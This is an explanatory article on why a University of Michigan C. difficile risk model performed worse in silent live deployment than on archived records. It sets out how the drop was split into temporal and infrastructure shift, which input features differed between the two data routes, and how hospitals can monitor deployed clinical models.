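# Jenna Wiens on why clinical prediction models perform differently after deployment

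## Background: models tested on archived records and used on live ones

Jenna Wiens is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who develops machine-learning methods for health care, including models that predict which hospital patients will become ill. Wiens's research group often studies robustness, which is whether a model that does well on the records used to build it will also do well in another hospital, in a later year or in daily use. In *AI in healthcare*, Moore quotes Wiens on a chest X-ray model that attributed one patient's breathing trouble to heart failure because of a pacemaker in the image, not because of anything in the heart itself. According to its University of Michigan research page, the group works with more than 30 clinicians and other specialists. It also tests some of its models on live hospital data.

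Clinical prediction models are rarely tested on live records. Researchers usually build and test a model on archived records, and the hospital then runs it on live ones, where it can be less accurate than it was in testing. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues, including Wiens, set out to measure and explain this drop in accuracy for one model at one hospital.

### The infection model

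The model predicts the risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can take over the gut when antibiotics have killed the normal flora. The infection (CDI) causes severe diarrhoea and sometimes death, and patients often acquire it in hospital. *A Generalizable, Data-Driven Approach to Predict Daily Risk of Clostridium difficile Infection* (Oh, Makar and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate of 293,300 healthcare-associated cases a year in the United States. Hospitals can isolate patients or review their antibiotics, but doing so for everyone costs too much. A risk model is meant to identify the patients for whom these measures are worthwhile.

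Each day, the model turns every adult inpatient's hospital record into 8,070 yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient had an order for a particular drug that day, is on a particular ward, or is in a particular age band. About two thirds of the features concern medications, either from the current stay or from stays in the previous 90 days.

The model is a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight. It adds up the weights of the features that are true of the patient that day and converts the sum *s* into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The group uses a "regularised" version, which penalises the square of every weight during training so that a feature that happened to accompany a handful of infections does not get a large weight.

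The weights also change during the stay, because each feature has one weight common to all days and an adjustment for the stage of the stay. Wiens, Guttag and Horvitz (2016), in *Patient Risk Stratification with Time-Varying Parameters*, built an earlier version for a large private hospital and divided the stay into six periods. A positive *C. difficile* test in the past year had a common weight of about 0.25, which by itself multiplied the odds of infection by 1.28. That history was the strongest predictor for the first five days, but from the tenth day onwards the patient's location in the hospital mattered more.

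For the Michigan model, Ötles and colleagues used 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. The patient developed the infection in 1,589 of them (0.9%). The team excluded stays of under three days, as well as patients who tested positive in the first two days, because they had probably caught the infection before admission. The team also drew three days at random from each stay so that long stays would not dominate the training.

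The timing of the data matters even at this stage. *Do no harm* (2019), a roadmap for machine learning in health care by Wiens, Saria and Goldenberg with ten co-authors, describes how clinicians reviewed the medications that one infection model associated with high risk and found oral vancomycin, a treatment for the infection. Doctors had started treatment before the diagnosis was recorded, so the model had learned from signs of their suspicion. The researchers solved the problem by training only on data up to two days before diagnosis.

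The group trains a separate model for each hospital. Wiens explained to Gavin and McGreevey, in *Predicting C. Diff Risk with Big Data and Machine Learning*, that hospitals differ in their patients, layouts and protocols, and in how staff use the record system. How staff use the record system also matters within a single hospital.

### Two routes from the bedside

Suppose a doctor at Michigan orders an antibiotic on a Monday morning. The order goes into the hospital's electronic health record system, made by the company Epic, and leaves it by two routes.

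The retrospective pipeline moves data to the research archive in two steps. A nightly job copies most of the day's data from Epic's working database into a second database, and another job, on a less regular schedule, reshapes the data and copies them into the archive. The process usually takes between a day and a week. By then the doctor may have cancelled the order or changed its end date, which Ötles and colleagues say happens frequently. A researcher who queries the archive a year later finds the final version of the order.

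Waiting a week for data would be too slow for a daily risk score, so the team built a prospective pipeline. Custom web services fetch the current stay's medications, vital signs and ward locations with a delay of less than eight hours. Staff may take up to eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift, to enter information that is not urgent. On Monday night, the model runs on the antibiotic order as the doctor first wrote it. If the doctor cancels the order on Tuesday, the same patient's Monday feature for that drug may be "yes" in the live data and "no" in the archived data.

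Laboratory results can have the opposite problem, where the live data lack something that the archive has. The laboratory's computer system sends results down both routes, but the flag that marks a result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. Oh and colleagues had built many of their laboratory features from such flags, such as "white blood cell count: high". A raised count on Monday afternoon could therefore be missing from the features computed on Monday night but present in the archived data for Monday.

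The archive is probably a better account of what happened to the patient than the live data, but it does not yet exist when someone has to decide what to do.

The live route still takes information about a patient's earlier stays largely from the archive's tables, and it uses the same code as the archive route to turn records into features. The archive route identifies inpatients by their patient classification codes, but these can change during a stay, so the live route uses the hospital census instead.

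Ötles and colleagues call the difference between the routes, for the same patients and dates, *infrastructure shift*. They distinguish it from *temporal shift*, which is change over time in patients, disease or clinical practice. Both are forms of dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates how temporal shift can affect a sepsis model trained on data from 2008 to 2010. In its scenario, 100 patients enter intensive care between 2017 and 2019, and 11 of them have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model misses one more of the 11 and raises seven more false alarms among the other 89 than it would if it performed as well as it did on patients from 2008 to 2010.

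### What the measures measure

Five invented patients can illustrate the three main measures of performance. The model gives risks of 0.9 and 0.4 to the two who later develop the infection, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three who do not.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. Here, the infected patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an infected and an uninfected patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

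The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where an infection counts as 1 and no infection as 0. A lower score is better. For these patients the squared differences are 0.01, 0.36, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, so the Brier score is 0.144.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome. If the hospital flags everyone above 0.45, one of the two flagged patients becomes infected, so the value is 50%. It is far lower for a rare infection. When Wiens and colleagues tested their 2016 model on 24,399 admissions, it flagged 2,440 patients, of whom 103 (4.2%) later tested positive, compared with about 1% of all patients. The 2019 roadmap recommends looking at measures like positive predictive value for rare outcomes such as CDI, because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would produce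 too many false alarms for a ward to handle.

A model can rank patients well and still give poor probabilities. Dividing all five scores above by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, since the order does not change, but raises the Brier score from 0.144 to 0.351. The Michigan model also gives poor probabilities, though they are too high rather than too low. On archived records from July 2019 to June 2020, with 157 infections in 25,341 encounters, it had an AUROC of 0.778 and a Brier score of 0.163. A rule that gave every patient the same 0.6% risk would be useless for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.5, but would have a Brier score of about 0.006. With so few infections, the model's Brier score implies that uninfected patients typically received scores somewhere near 0.4.

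Some of that excess arises because Ötles and colleagues judged each encounter by its highest daily score. They describe the agreement between predicted and actual risk as "fair", which seems too favorable.

How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. A hospital that wants to review the 5% of patients with the highest scores only needs the scores to rank patients correctly, but a doctor who reads 0.4 as a 40% chance of infection will be badly misled. The team studied an intermediate case. It set the threshold in advance, at the 95th percentile of scores from 2018–19, so if scores later rise or fall overall, the threshold will flag more or fewer patients than planned.

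All three measures compare predictions with outcomes, and a model in use can change the outcomes. If a model flags 50 patients and four of them would become infected, its positive predictive value is 8%. If nurses see the flags and prevent two of the infections, the measured value drops to 4%, even though the predictions are just as good. Silent deployment avoids this by running the model on current patients without showing its predictions to clinicians. At Michigan, the scores went to a secure server that only the research team could access.

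Wiens and colleagues had already recommended silent testing before 2021. In their 2019 roadmap, they called it critical before any use in patient care. In their slightly different version, a group of clinical experts sees the predictions in real time but does not act on them. They said this would let clinicians find and review errors, and did not give possible differences between live and archived data as a reason. They came close to that point elsewhere in the paper, where they tell researchers to ask how and when each item of data was collected and to use billing codes as inputs only if the codes are available at the time of prediction.

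### Time as the usual suspect

Before 2021, most researchers who expected models to get worse after deployment, including Wiens, thought the cause would be changes over time. The 2016 paper predicts that its model will deteriorate as a hospital's patients, buildings, protocols and staff change, and as record systems change what they collect and what the variables mean.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, states the general view well. Its main example is the University of Michigan's hospital, which switched off a commercial sepsis model in April 2020 after the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and, with it, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, on the same episode, also attributes dataset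 shift to a changed mix of patients.

The letter's checklist for hospitals covers changes in technology, including new scanners, new diagnosis codes and software updates that quietly redefine a variable. But nearly every item involves either a change on a certain date or a model's move to a new place. A hospital where nothing had changed could complete the checklist, find no problem, and still be giving its model data that differ from the archived records.

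The common view was reasonable, and the evidence for temporal shift was real, but the usual studies could not have revealed any other cause. Comparing archived records from two different years cannot show differences between the archive and the live feed, because both sets come from the archive. Comparing last year's archived test with this year's live results does include the live feed, but it mixes the effects of time and data source. Separating them requires data on the same patients on the same days from both the archive and the live feed.

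Few groups had studied how prediction models perform in live use. Ötles and colleagues point to live trials of software that screens for diabetic eye disease, but that software works from images, which are much the same in development and in use. Two other teams had run models on live hospital records, one to predict emergencies that call for resuscitation and the other to predict deaths in hospital, but neither traced why live and archived performance differed. In December 2024, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* still described live performance as understudied.

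The resources required are a large part of the explanation. In 2018, Oh and colleagues called live testing the logical next step for the infection model and warned that it would take "considerably more resources". A hospital has to build the second pipeline and keep it running, then wait for the archive to catch up before extracting the same patients' data again. The infection is also rare. At Michigan, a year and more than 25,000 encounters produced fewer than 200 cases from which to judge the model.

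## How the performance gap was measured and divided

The Michigan team ran the infection model in silent deployment from 10 July 2020 to 30 June 2021. The run covered 26,864 encounters, and the patient developed CDI in 188 of them (0.7%). For comparison, Ötles and colleagues used archived records from the same dates a year earlier, with 25,341 encounters and 157 infections (0.6%). The patients in the two years were similar. Their median age was 59 in 2019–20 and 60 in 2020–21, and in both years 51% were women and the median stay was five days.

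During the live run, the model produced no scores on 10 of the 356 days because of a problem between mid-December and February with the feed that reports admissions, discharges and transfers. The outage explains most of the largest differences between live and archived scores. Only 46 encounters had scores that differed by 0.5 or more, and 41 of those included many of the failed days.

### Three datasets

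To separate the effects of time and data source, the team waited until the live year's records had reached the archive, then extracted the same 26,864 encounters again, this time through the retrospective pipeline. This gave three datasets on which to test the same model.

| Dataset | Encounters | AUROC (95% interval) | Brier score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive 2019–20 | 25,341 | 0.778 (0.744 to 0.815) | 0.163 (0.161 to 0.165) |
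| Archive 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.783 (0.755 to 0.815) | 0.186 (0.184 to 0.188) |
| Live 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.767 (0.737 to 0.801) | 0.189 (0.186 to 0.191) |

The two archive datasets come through the same pipeline but cover different years. The two datasets for 2020–21 cover the same patients and days but come through different pipelines. If p(D) is the model's performance on dataset D, and a higher value is better, then:

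- performance gap = p(archive 2019–20) − p(live 2020–21)
- temporal part = p(archive 2019–20) − p(archive 2020–21)
- infrastructure part = p(archive 2020–21) − p(live 2020–21)

The two parts always add up to the gap, because p(archive 2020–21) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and cancels out. For the AUROC, the figures are:

- performance gap = 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011
- temporal part = 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
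- infrastructure part = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

A positive number means performance fell. On archived data, the model ranked patients slightly better in 2020–21 than in the year before, but using live data lowered its performance by more than that improvement. Out of 1,000 pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient from 2020–21, the model scored the infected patient higher in 783 pairs with archived data and 767 with live data.

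The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who later became infected, fell more noticeably. At the threshold the team had chosen in advance, it was 3.6% on archived data from 2019–20 and 2.6% in live use in 2020–21. Infections were slightly more common in the live year, which alone should have raised it. A flagged patient was nearly six times as likely as the average patient to become infected in 2019–20, but less than four times as likely in 2020–21. Ötles and colleagues give no positive predictive value for the archived version of the 2020–21 data, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from changes over time and how much from infrastructure.

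### Ranking and probabilities give opposite answers

A lower Brier score is better, so the team negated it before using the formulas. The gap was 0.025, of which 0.023 (about nine tenths) came from the change of year and 0.002 from infrastructure. The rounded scores in the table give 0.026 for the gap and 0.003 for the infrastructure part.

In their abstract, Ötles and colleagues describe the performance gap as "primarily due to infrastructure shift and not temporal shift". This is true of their estimates for ranking, but they acknowledge in the body of the paper that they found the opposite for probabilities.

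The two results are compatible, because a general rise in the scores would leave the ranking unchanged but worsen probabilities that were already too high. A rule that assigns every patient the average risk *q* has a Brier score of *q* − *q*² (Hoessly, 2026, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*). For the live year this is about 0.007, and the model's score of 0.189 was 27 times as high.

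Hoessly warns that the Brier score does not directly measure calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk, because it also depends on how the true risks vary between patients. This makes little difference here because the infection is so rare. The 188 infected patients contributed at most 0.007 to the live Brier score, so nearly all of it came from uninfected patients whose predicted risks were too high.

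Hoessly also advises against comparing Brier scores between groups with different rates of the outcome. But the rise in the infection rate from 0.6% to 0.7% increases *q* − *q*² only from about 0.006 to 0.007, which is far too little to explain why the Brier score worsened by 0.023. A general increase of a few hundredths in the model's risk scores would be enough. It would also push more uninfected patients over the fixed threshold, which fits the slightly lower specificity (the share of uninfected patients the model doesn't flag) in the live year.

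### How much could be chance

The team used the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. They drew encounters at random from a dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample was as large as the original, and then measured performance on the sample. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In *Machine Learning for Healthcare*, a doctoral thesis that Wiens co-supervised, Ötles (2022) gives an interval for each part of the gap.

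| | AUROC (95% interval) | Brier score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance gap | 0.011 (−0.033 to 0.056) | 0.025 (0.016 to 0.110) |
| Temporal part | −0.005 (−0.051 to 0.036) | 0.023 (−0.003 to 0.084) |
| Infrastructure part | 0.016 (−0.022 to 0.058) | 0.002 (−0.021 to 0.064) |

Only the interval for the overall gap in the Brier score excludes zero. For the AUROC, the results are compatible with a substantial loss from the live feed, no effect, or a small gain.

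The model's AUROC on archived data also fell from 0.794 in 2018–19 to 0.778 a year later. That drop of 0.016, which involved no live data, is as large as the estimated effect of infrastructure and larger than the whole performance gap. The 2018–19 figure may be slightly too high, because the team had used data from 2018 when deciding which rare features to discard.

The interval for the infrastructure part is probably wider than it should be. The team drew bootstrap samples separately for each dataset, even though archive 2020–21 and live 2020–21 contain the same patients. If both datasets used the same sampled patients, a sample with many hard-to-rank patients should lower the AUROC on both, and the difference between them should change little. With separate samples, one dataset can get more of these patients than the other, which adds variation to the difference.

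The size of the advantage depends on how strongly the two AUROCs are correlated from sample to sample. Ötles and colleagues do not report this, but they report a correlation of 0.9 between the live and archived scores. If the AUROCs' correlation were also 0.9, the interval for the infrastructure part would run from about 0.002 to 0.030 and exclude zero. If it were 0.8, the interval would run from about −0.004 to 0.036 and include zero. The team could check whether the interval includes zero with its existing data, by drawing the same patients from both datasets.

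The intervals for the Brier score are harder to make sense of. Each dataset's score has an interval of about ±0.002, so the difference of 0.023 between the two archived years should be uncertain by only about 0.003, but the published interval runs from −0.003 to 0.084. If the narrow intervals are right, the study's best-supported result is that the predicted probabilities became less accurate over time.

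Ötles accepts in his thesis that the gap in AUROC was not statistically significant, but argues that infrastructure shift is still worth removing because developers can control it and often cannot foresee temporal shift. He adds that minor improvements usually take extra data or a long search for a better model, so removing an avoidable loss may be a good use of limited resources. This is a good reason to repair a faulty pipeline, but the estimate of 0.016 remains just as uncertain.

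### March, May and the pandemic

*C. difficile* infections vary with the season, so the team also compared the two years month by month. Live performance in 2020–21 differed significantly from archived performance in 2019–20 only in March and May, when it was worse. In the other months it was about the same or better.

These monthly results rest on few infections, about 13 a month in the archived year and 16 in the live one. They could also plausibly be due to chance. If there were no real differences, twelve independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce two or more significant results about 12% of the time.

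Ötles and colleagues attribute the March result to COVID-19. They found that infections were much easier to predict in March 2020 than in March 2021, and think this was because the hospital changed its operations so much when the pandemic began. It opened new units for COVID-19 patients, and far fewer patients came to many of its existing services. The team does not offer a separate explanation for May.

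The team also compared months in 2020 with the same months in 2019. The AUROC was generally slightly higher during the pandemic, except in April, when there were few infections and the estimate was very uncertain. The team hypothesised that stricter precautions may have reduced the spread of the bacterium within the hospital, so that a larger share of the remaining cases were easier to predict. The official definition of a hospital-acquired infection depends largely on when the patient tests positive, so it includes some patients who already carried the bacterium on admission. For these patients, the model only has to identify susceptibility, for example after a course of antibiotics. Predicting which patients will catch the bacterium in hospital is harder because they have to be both susceptible and exposed to it.

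This is plausible, but the team did not test it by checking where patients had acquired the bacterium. If the precautions had prevented many infections, one might also expect the infection rate to fall, but it rose from 0.6% to 0.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the paper's conclusion that temporal shift did not make the model's ranking worse, which the team finds "reassuring." The pandemic affected only about the last four months of the comparison year but all of the live year, so an easier task would have raised performance more in the live year. The temporal part of −0.005 may then combine an ordinary decline with a temporary boost from the pandemic. Such a decline seems possible because performance fell from 0.794 to 0.778 between the two earlier years.

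### What the division leaves out

The team had data for three of the four combinations of year and pipeline. It had no live data for 2019–20 because the silent deployment had not begun. The team therefore compared the years first, using archived data, and then the pipelines, using data from 2020–21. The reverse order would have required the missing live data from 2019–20.

The two paths divide the gap in the same way only if the live feed lowers performance by the same amount in both years. If a live feed in 2019–20 had given an AUROC of 0.775, the infrastructure part on the other path would be 0.778 − 0.775 = 0.003 and the temporal part would be 0.775 − 0.767 = 0.008. The gap would still be 0.011, but most of it would now be temporal.

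The live feed could easily have reduced performance more in one year than in the other. For instance, the feed's outage happened in the winter of 2020–21. In the thesis, Ötles also gives the example of a live pipeline that processes an important diagnosis code wrongly. The fault does more harm as more patients have that diagnosis, so a change in the patients makes an infrastructure problem worse. The single path attributes all of this extra harm to infrastructure.

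The same difficulty arises in other attempts to explain why a model does worse in use. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, studied a medical chatbot trial in which accuracy at identifying conditions fell from 95% in a standard test to 34% when members of the public used the chatbots. They divided the drop among several causes, but noted that each cause's share depends on the order of the calculation. They recommend using the shares only as a rough guide to which causes matter most, and having more confidence in a cause whose share is large when calculated in several different orders.

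Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, deal with the problem by calculating each cause's contribution in every possible order and taking the average, called the Shapley value. In the invented example above, infrastructure would contribute (0.016 + 0.003) / 2 = 0.0095 and time would contribute (−0.005 + 0.008) / 2 = 0.0015. This calculation needs a figure for the missing combination, which Zhang and colleagues estimate by giving more weight to some of the observed cases. Michigan could in principle give more weight to patients from 2020–21 who resemble those of 2019–20, then measure performance on their live data. But that would assume the live feed differed from the archive in the same way in both years, which is in doubt.

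The team's path is the right one for a hospital that wants to know what it would gain by repairing its current pipeline, because it measures how much the live feed reduced performance in the year the hospital was using it. The path is less suitable for deciding whether time or infrastructure matters more in general.

The age of the archived records also affects the division. Some had been archived for more than two years when the team analysed them, but the latest records from 2020–21 were only weeks old, and staff might still correct them. The team notes that repeating the extraction later could increase the infrastructure part, but expects little change because most corrections happen within 30 days of discharge.

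Patient selection further complicates the division. The team selected patients by class codes for the 2019–20 archive dataset but by the hospital census for the live run. For the 2020–21 archive dataset, it extracted the patients whom the live run had observed. The two archive datasets therefore differ in how patients were selected, and the effect of that difference counts towards the temporal part of the gap, even though the team switched to the census because of the live infrastructure.

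This problem does not affect the infrastructure part of the gap (0.016), which compares the same patients. But the temporal part (−0.005) combines real changes over time with any effect of the new selection method, which could be in either direction. If the census left out patients who were hard to rank, the model would seem to have improved over time when it had not. Extracting the 2020–21 data from the archive again, using class codes to select the patients, would separate the two effects.

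## Which data differed, and what to repair and monitor

The live and archived versions of the 2020–21 data cover the same patients on the same days, so the team could compare individual values as well as overall performance.

For each encounter, Ötles and colleagues compared the highest daily scores from the two pipelines. The correlation was 0.9, so the pipelines mostly agreed on who was at high risk, although many pairs of scores differed noticeably. Most of the very large differences involved patients who were in hospital during the feed's outage, usually for more than seven of the ten days without scores. If a patient's riskiest days went unscored, their highest recorded score would have understated their risk.

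The team then compared the live and archived values of each yes-or-no feature on each patient-day. Of the 8,070 features, 6,178 (77%) differed at least once. That figure means little, because a single late correction in the year's 80,000 or more patient-days is enough for a feature to count as different. Only 1,612 features (20%) differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Even a frequent mismatch has little effect on the predictions if the model gives that feature almost no weight.

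### Swapping in the archived values

To find out which mismatches affected the ranking, the team replaced one group of live inputs with the archived values for the same patients and days, left the other inputs unchanged, and measured the AUROC again. This feature swap was demanding to compute, so the team ran it only at the midpoint of the study, on data from 10 July to 21 December 2020. The feed's outage began around the end of that period, so it can explain little of the result.

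| Inputs replaced with archived values | Features | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.769 | – |
| Medication history (previous 90 days) | 2,731 | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Current medications | 2,731 | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Ward locations | 932 | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 508 | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Past diagnoses | 983 | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 17 | 0.766 | −0.003 |

Four other groups, including body mass index and home county, each added 0.001, and the remaining ten made no difference to three decimal places.

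Medication history clearly made the largest difference. The other changes are hard to interpret because Ötles and colleagues give no intervals for them. Archived ward locations improved the ranking by 0.003 and archived vital signs worsened it by the same amount, so if the second result is treated as noise, the first may be noise too.

The seven gains add up to 0.030, almost twice the 0.016 that the team estimated for infrastructure as a whole. The two figures cover different periods, but the sum would be unreliable even if they covered the same one, because two swaps can correct the same pair of patients. Suppose the live features of an infected patient add up to 1.0 and those of an uninfected patient to 1.4, so the model ranks them wrongly. If the archived medication history adds 0.5 to the infected patient's total, and the archived locations also add 0.5, either swap alone corrects the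 pair, and adding the two gains counts that pair twice. If each swap added 0.3 instead, neither would correct the pair alone, but the two together would.

Medication history matters most, which is surprising because the record of a patient's drugs from an earlier stay should already be settled. Ötles and colleagues give two reasons. Records can take a week to reach the archive, so the live pipeline has to fill in the most recent part of the history from its own tables. It also has to identify earlier inpatient stays from patient classification codes that can change later. A patient who goes home on Friday and returns on Monday may therefore have different drug histories in the live and archived data. Such errors probably reduce this model's accuracy, because recent antibiotics are a major cause of the infection.

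### Faults in the feed and hindsight in the archive

The team traced the mismatches to two causes, one of which is error in the live feed. Epic sent the same ward locations through both routes, but the routes converted them inconsistently. The two routes share feature code, but it runs only after this conversion, so it could not prevent the mismatch.

The other cause is that records change after staff first enter them, as with cancelled orders and late abnormality flags. The name of a laboratory result can also change when an initial finding leads to further testing, and staff may backdate vital signs.

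A feature swap cannot distinguish between these causes. If the live feed has the wrong ward code, the archived value gives the model information it should have had. But if a doctor cancels Monday's antibiotic order on Tuesday, the archived value for Monday gives the model information from Tuesday. Either swap could raise the AUROC, but a live system could achieve only the first gain. Some of the archived AUROC of 0.783 may depend on later information, so even a perfect live pipeline might not reach it.

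The team could estimate how much of the mismatch a better feed would fix by checking when each archived value entered the record. If a value was recorded before the model ran, the feed caused the mismatch, but no feed could have supplied a value recorded afterwards. Medication history probably includes both kinds of mismatch. A faster feed could deliver last week's drugs, but not a change made to a classification code next week.

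In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) found strong signs that a London hospital trust's archived data included information entered too late for a live forecast. They wanted to predict how many patients would need intensive care after planned surgery. They built a simple model from routine clinical data and a richer one that also used booking and preassessment forms. These forms were 85–95% complete in the archive but only 45–55% complete in the live data, because staff had not yet entered much of the information.

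The richer model forecast at least as well as the simple model at all three of the trust's sites on archived data, but worse at all three on live data. At the largest site, the richer model's typical error on archived data was 0.98 beds, compared with 1.10 for the simple model. On live data, the errors were 1.37 and 1.28 beds. The hospital's existing bed-planning system also identified more of the intensive care admissions in the archived data (80%) than in the live data from the day before surgery (61%).

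The live test covered only 710 operations over three weeks, so the differences in error are uncertain. The difference in completeness is much harder to attribute to chance. If the result holds, hindsight can not only make a model look too good but also lead developers to choose the wrong one.

### Repairing the feed or the training data

The two causes need opposite repairs. If the live feed caused the difference, the hospital should make the live data match the archive. For ward locations, Ötles and colleagues propose rebuilding the live pipeline to use the archive's processing code.

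When records change after entry, it makes more sense to train the model on data that resemble the live feed, even if this means giving up information. The Michigan team replaced medication orders with medication administrations, which record the doses patients received, because a doctor can cancel an order but not a dose already given. The disadvantage is that the model receives information about a new antibiotic slightly later, since the order comes before the first dose. Ötles and colleagues do not report how much this change improved live performance.

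Such repairs may lower performance on archived data, which would narrow the performance gap even if live performance did not improve. A model that guessed at random would have no gap, because its AUROC would be 0.5 on both datasets. Improvement in live performance is therefore a better measure of success than the size of the gap.

A more general solution is a database that preserves what it contained at every past moment. Ötles and colleagues point to a system Netflix built for this purpose. With a similar hospital database, a researcher could train a model on Monday's records as they stood on Monday night. Most hospital databases overwrite old values, which rarely matters for patient care but causes problems for training models.

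Saving the inputs each time the model runs takes less work. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Stanford that stores the features behind every prediction and adds the outcome once it is known. The stored features include only information that was available when the model ran, but examples of a rare outcome accumulate slowly. The Michigan model was trained on 1,589 infections. There were 188 in the year of live use, and at that rate it would take more than eight years to collect as many.

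A faster approach would be to simulate delays in the archived data, for example by hiding each abnormality flag until a day after its result. This requires an archive that records when each value arrived.

Corbin and colleagues also silently deployed twelve models that each predicted whether a laboratory result would be abnormal. The AUROC of every model was between 0.01 and 0.08 lower on live data than on archived data. They list possible causes, including changes over time, imperfect matching between the two data sources, and data that seem available in the archive but are not available live. They did not measure these causes separately, and the live test began more than a year after the archived data ended. Still, eleven of the twelve models lost at least 0.02, compared with 0.011 at Michigan, so Michigan's small gap may not be typical.

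### A monitoring routine

Hospitals also need to notice new problems after repairing the old ones. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The Michigan findings suggest a routine of checking the feed, comparing live values with settled ones, tracking the inputs, and measuring performance.

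A hospital can check that its data feed is running by comparing the number of patients scored each day with the usual number, which would have exposed Michigan's outage quickly. It should also check how old the newest data are, because some data arrived late during the outage.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring framework, in which this kind of check is part of "system integrity". That category covers uptime, software errors and the unintended effects of changes to surrounding computer systems. The framework also covers performance and impact, meaning whether the system still benefits patients and clinicians. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act, and what they should do. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring may be too expensive for hospitals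 with few resources.

About 30 days after discharge, when most corrections are complete, a hospital could extract its patients' data again from the archive, count how often each feature differs from its live value, and compare the model's scores on the two versions. This would catch faults present since the first day of deployment, which a search for recent changes would miss. The comparison doesn't require outcomes, so it could use all 26,864 of Michigan's encounters, whereas an estimate of the AUROC is limited by the 188 infections.

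A model's inputs are worth monitoring over time. The Michigan team tested whether each feature had become more or less common across its two archived years. After correcting for the number of tests, it found significant changes in 116 features (1.4%), mostly medications and ward locations, and it attributes many of these changes to the pandemic. Tracking frequencies cannot replace the paired comparison, because if the feed drops a drug order for one patient and wrongly adds the same order for another, the drug's frequency stays the same.

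Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, tested a more automated method on the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Greater Toronto Area. Their model predicted death within two weeks. They used a moving 14-day window to check whether the distribution of the model's outputs had changed, instead of testing each input. The method detected changes in how often one hospital used two blood tests, and a shift in April 2020 during the first wave of COVID-19. It detected no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive version of a third blood test.

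The Toronto team simulated deployment with archived records from 2010 to 2020, so its results do not cover infrastructure shift. The team reports that updating the model after each detected shift raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is hard to believe, because even if the updated model had been perfect, the unchanged one would have had an AUROC of only 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

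Some changes in the inputs come from record-keeping rather than from the patients. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator of AI Performance Variations*, studied hospital records from 2008 to 2019. The main break in the data came when the hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes, and the performance of models that predicted deaths changed at about the same time.

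Inputs can change without making predictions worse, as two silent deployments at Stanford illustrate. In *Monitoring Approaches for a Pediatric Chronic Kidney Disease Machine Learning Model*, Morse, Brown and colleagues (2022) found that 66 of their model's 75 inputs differed significantly between archived and live data. A second model, using only those inputs, distinguished archived from live patients with an AUROC of 0.71. A year later, when the outcomes were available, they found that the kidney model's own AUROC had dropped from 0.76 to 0.63.

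*Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) also reports differences between archived and live inputs, and a software update changed the names of medications during the study. But the model performed about as well on live data (AUROC 0.77) as on archived data (0.76).

Neither result is precise. Only 20 children in Morse and colleagues' live data were known to have developed kidney disease, and the interval for Kim and colleagues' live AUROC runs from 0.66 to 0.87. Even so, together they suggest that a hospital should investigate a change in inputs but not switch off a model on that evidence alone.

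**Hospitals should measure performance when outcomes arrive.** Dolin and colleagues recommend separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a fall in performance. To test for a fall in performance, the hospital chooses a tolerance τ, the largest fall it considers acceptable. The null hypothesis is that performance has fallen by no more than τ from its earlier level, and the hospital acts if the data give strong enough evidence against this hypothesis.

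The separation is sensible, but their scheme tests performance only after detecting a change in the data. Morse and colleagues warn that a model may be sensitive to changes too small to reach statistical significance, so testing performance on a fixed schedule as well would be safer.

For rare outcomes, such a test will detect only large declines. The Michigan interval for the AUROC gap implies a standard error of about 0.023. If the hospital tolerated a fall of 0.02, a one-sided test at the 5% level would raise an alarm only after a measured fall of about 0.057, from 0.778 to roughly 0.72, even with a full year of data. Staff who act on the scores may also change the outcomes, which makes performance harder to measure. A hospital with so few cases would have to rely heavily on the other three checks.

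### Updating a model without disrupting its users

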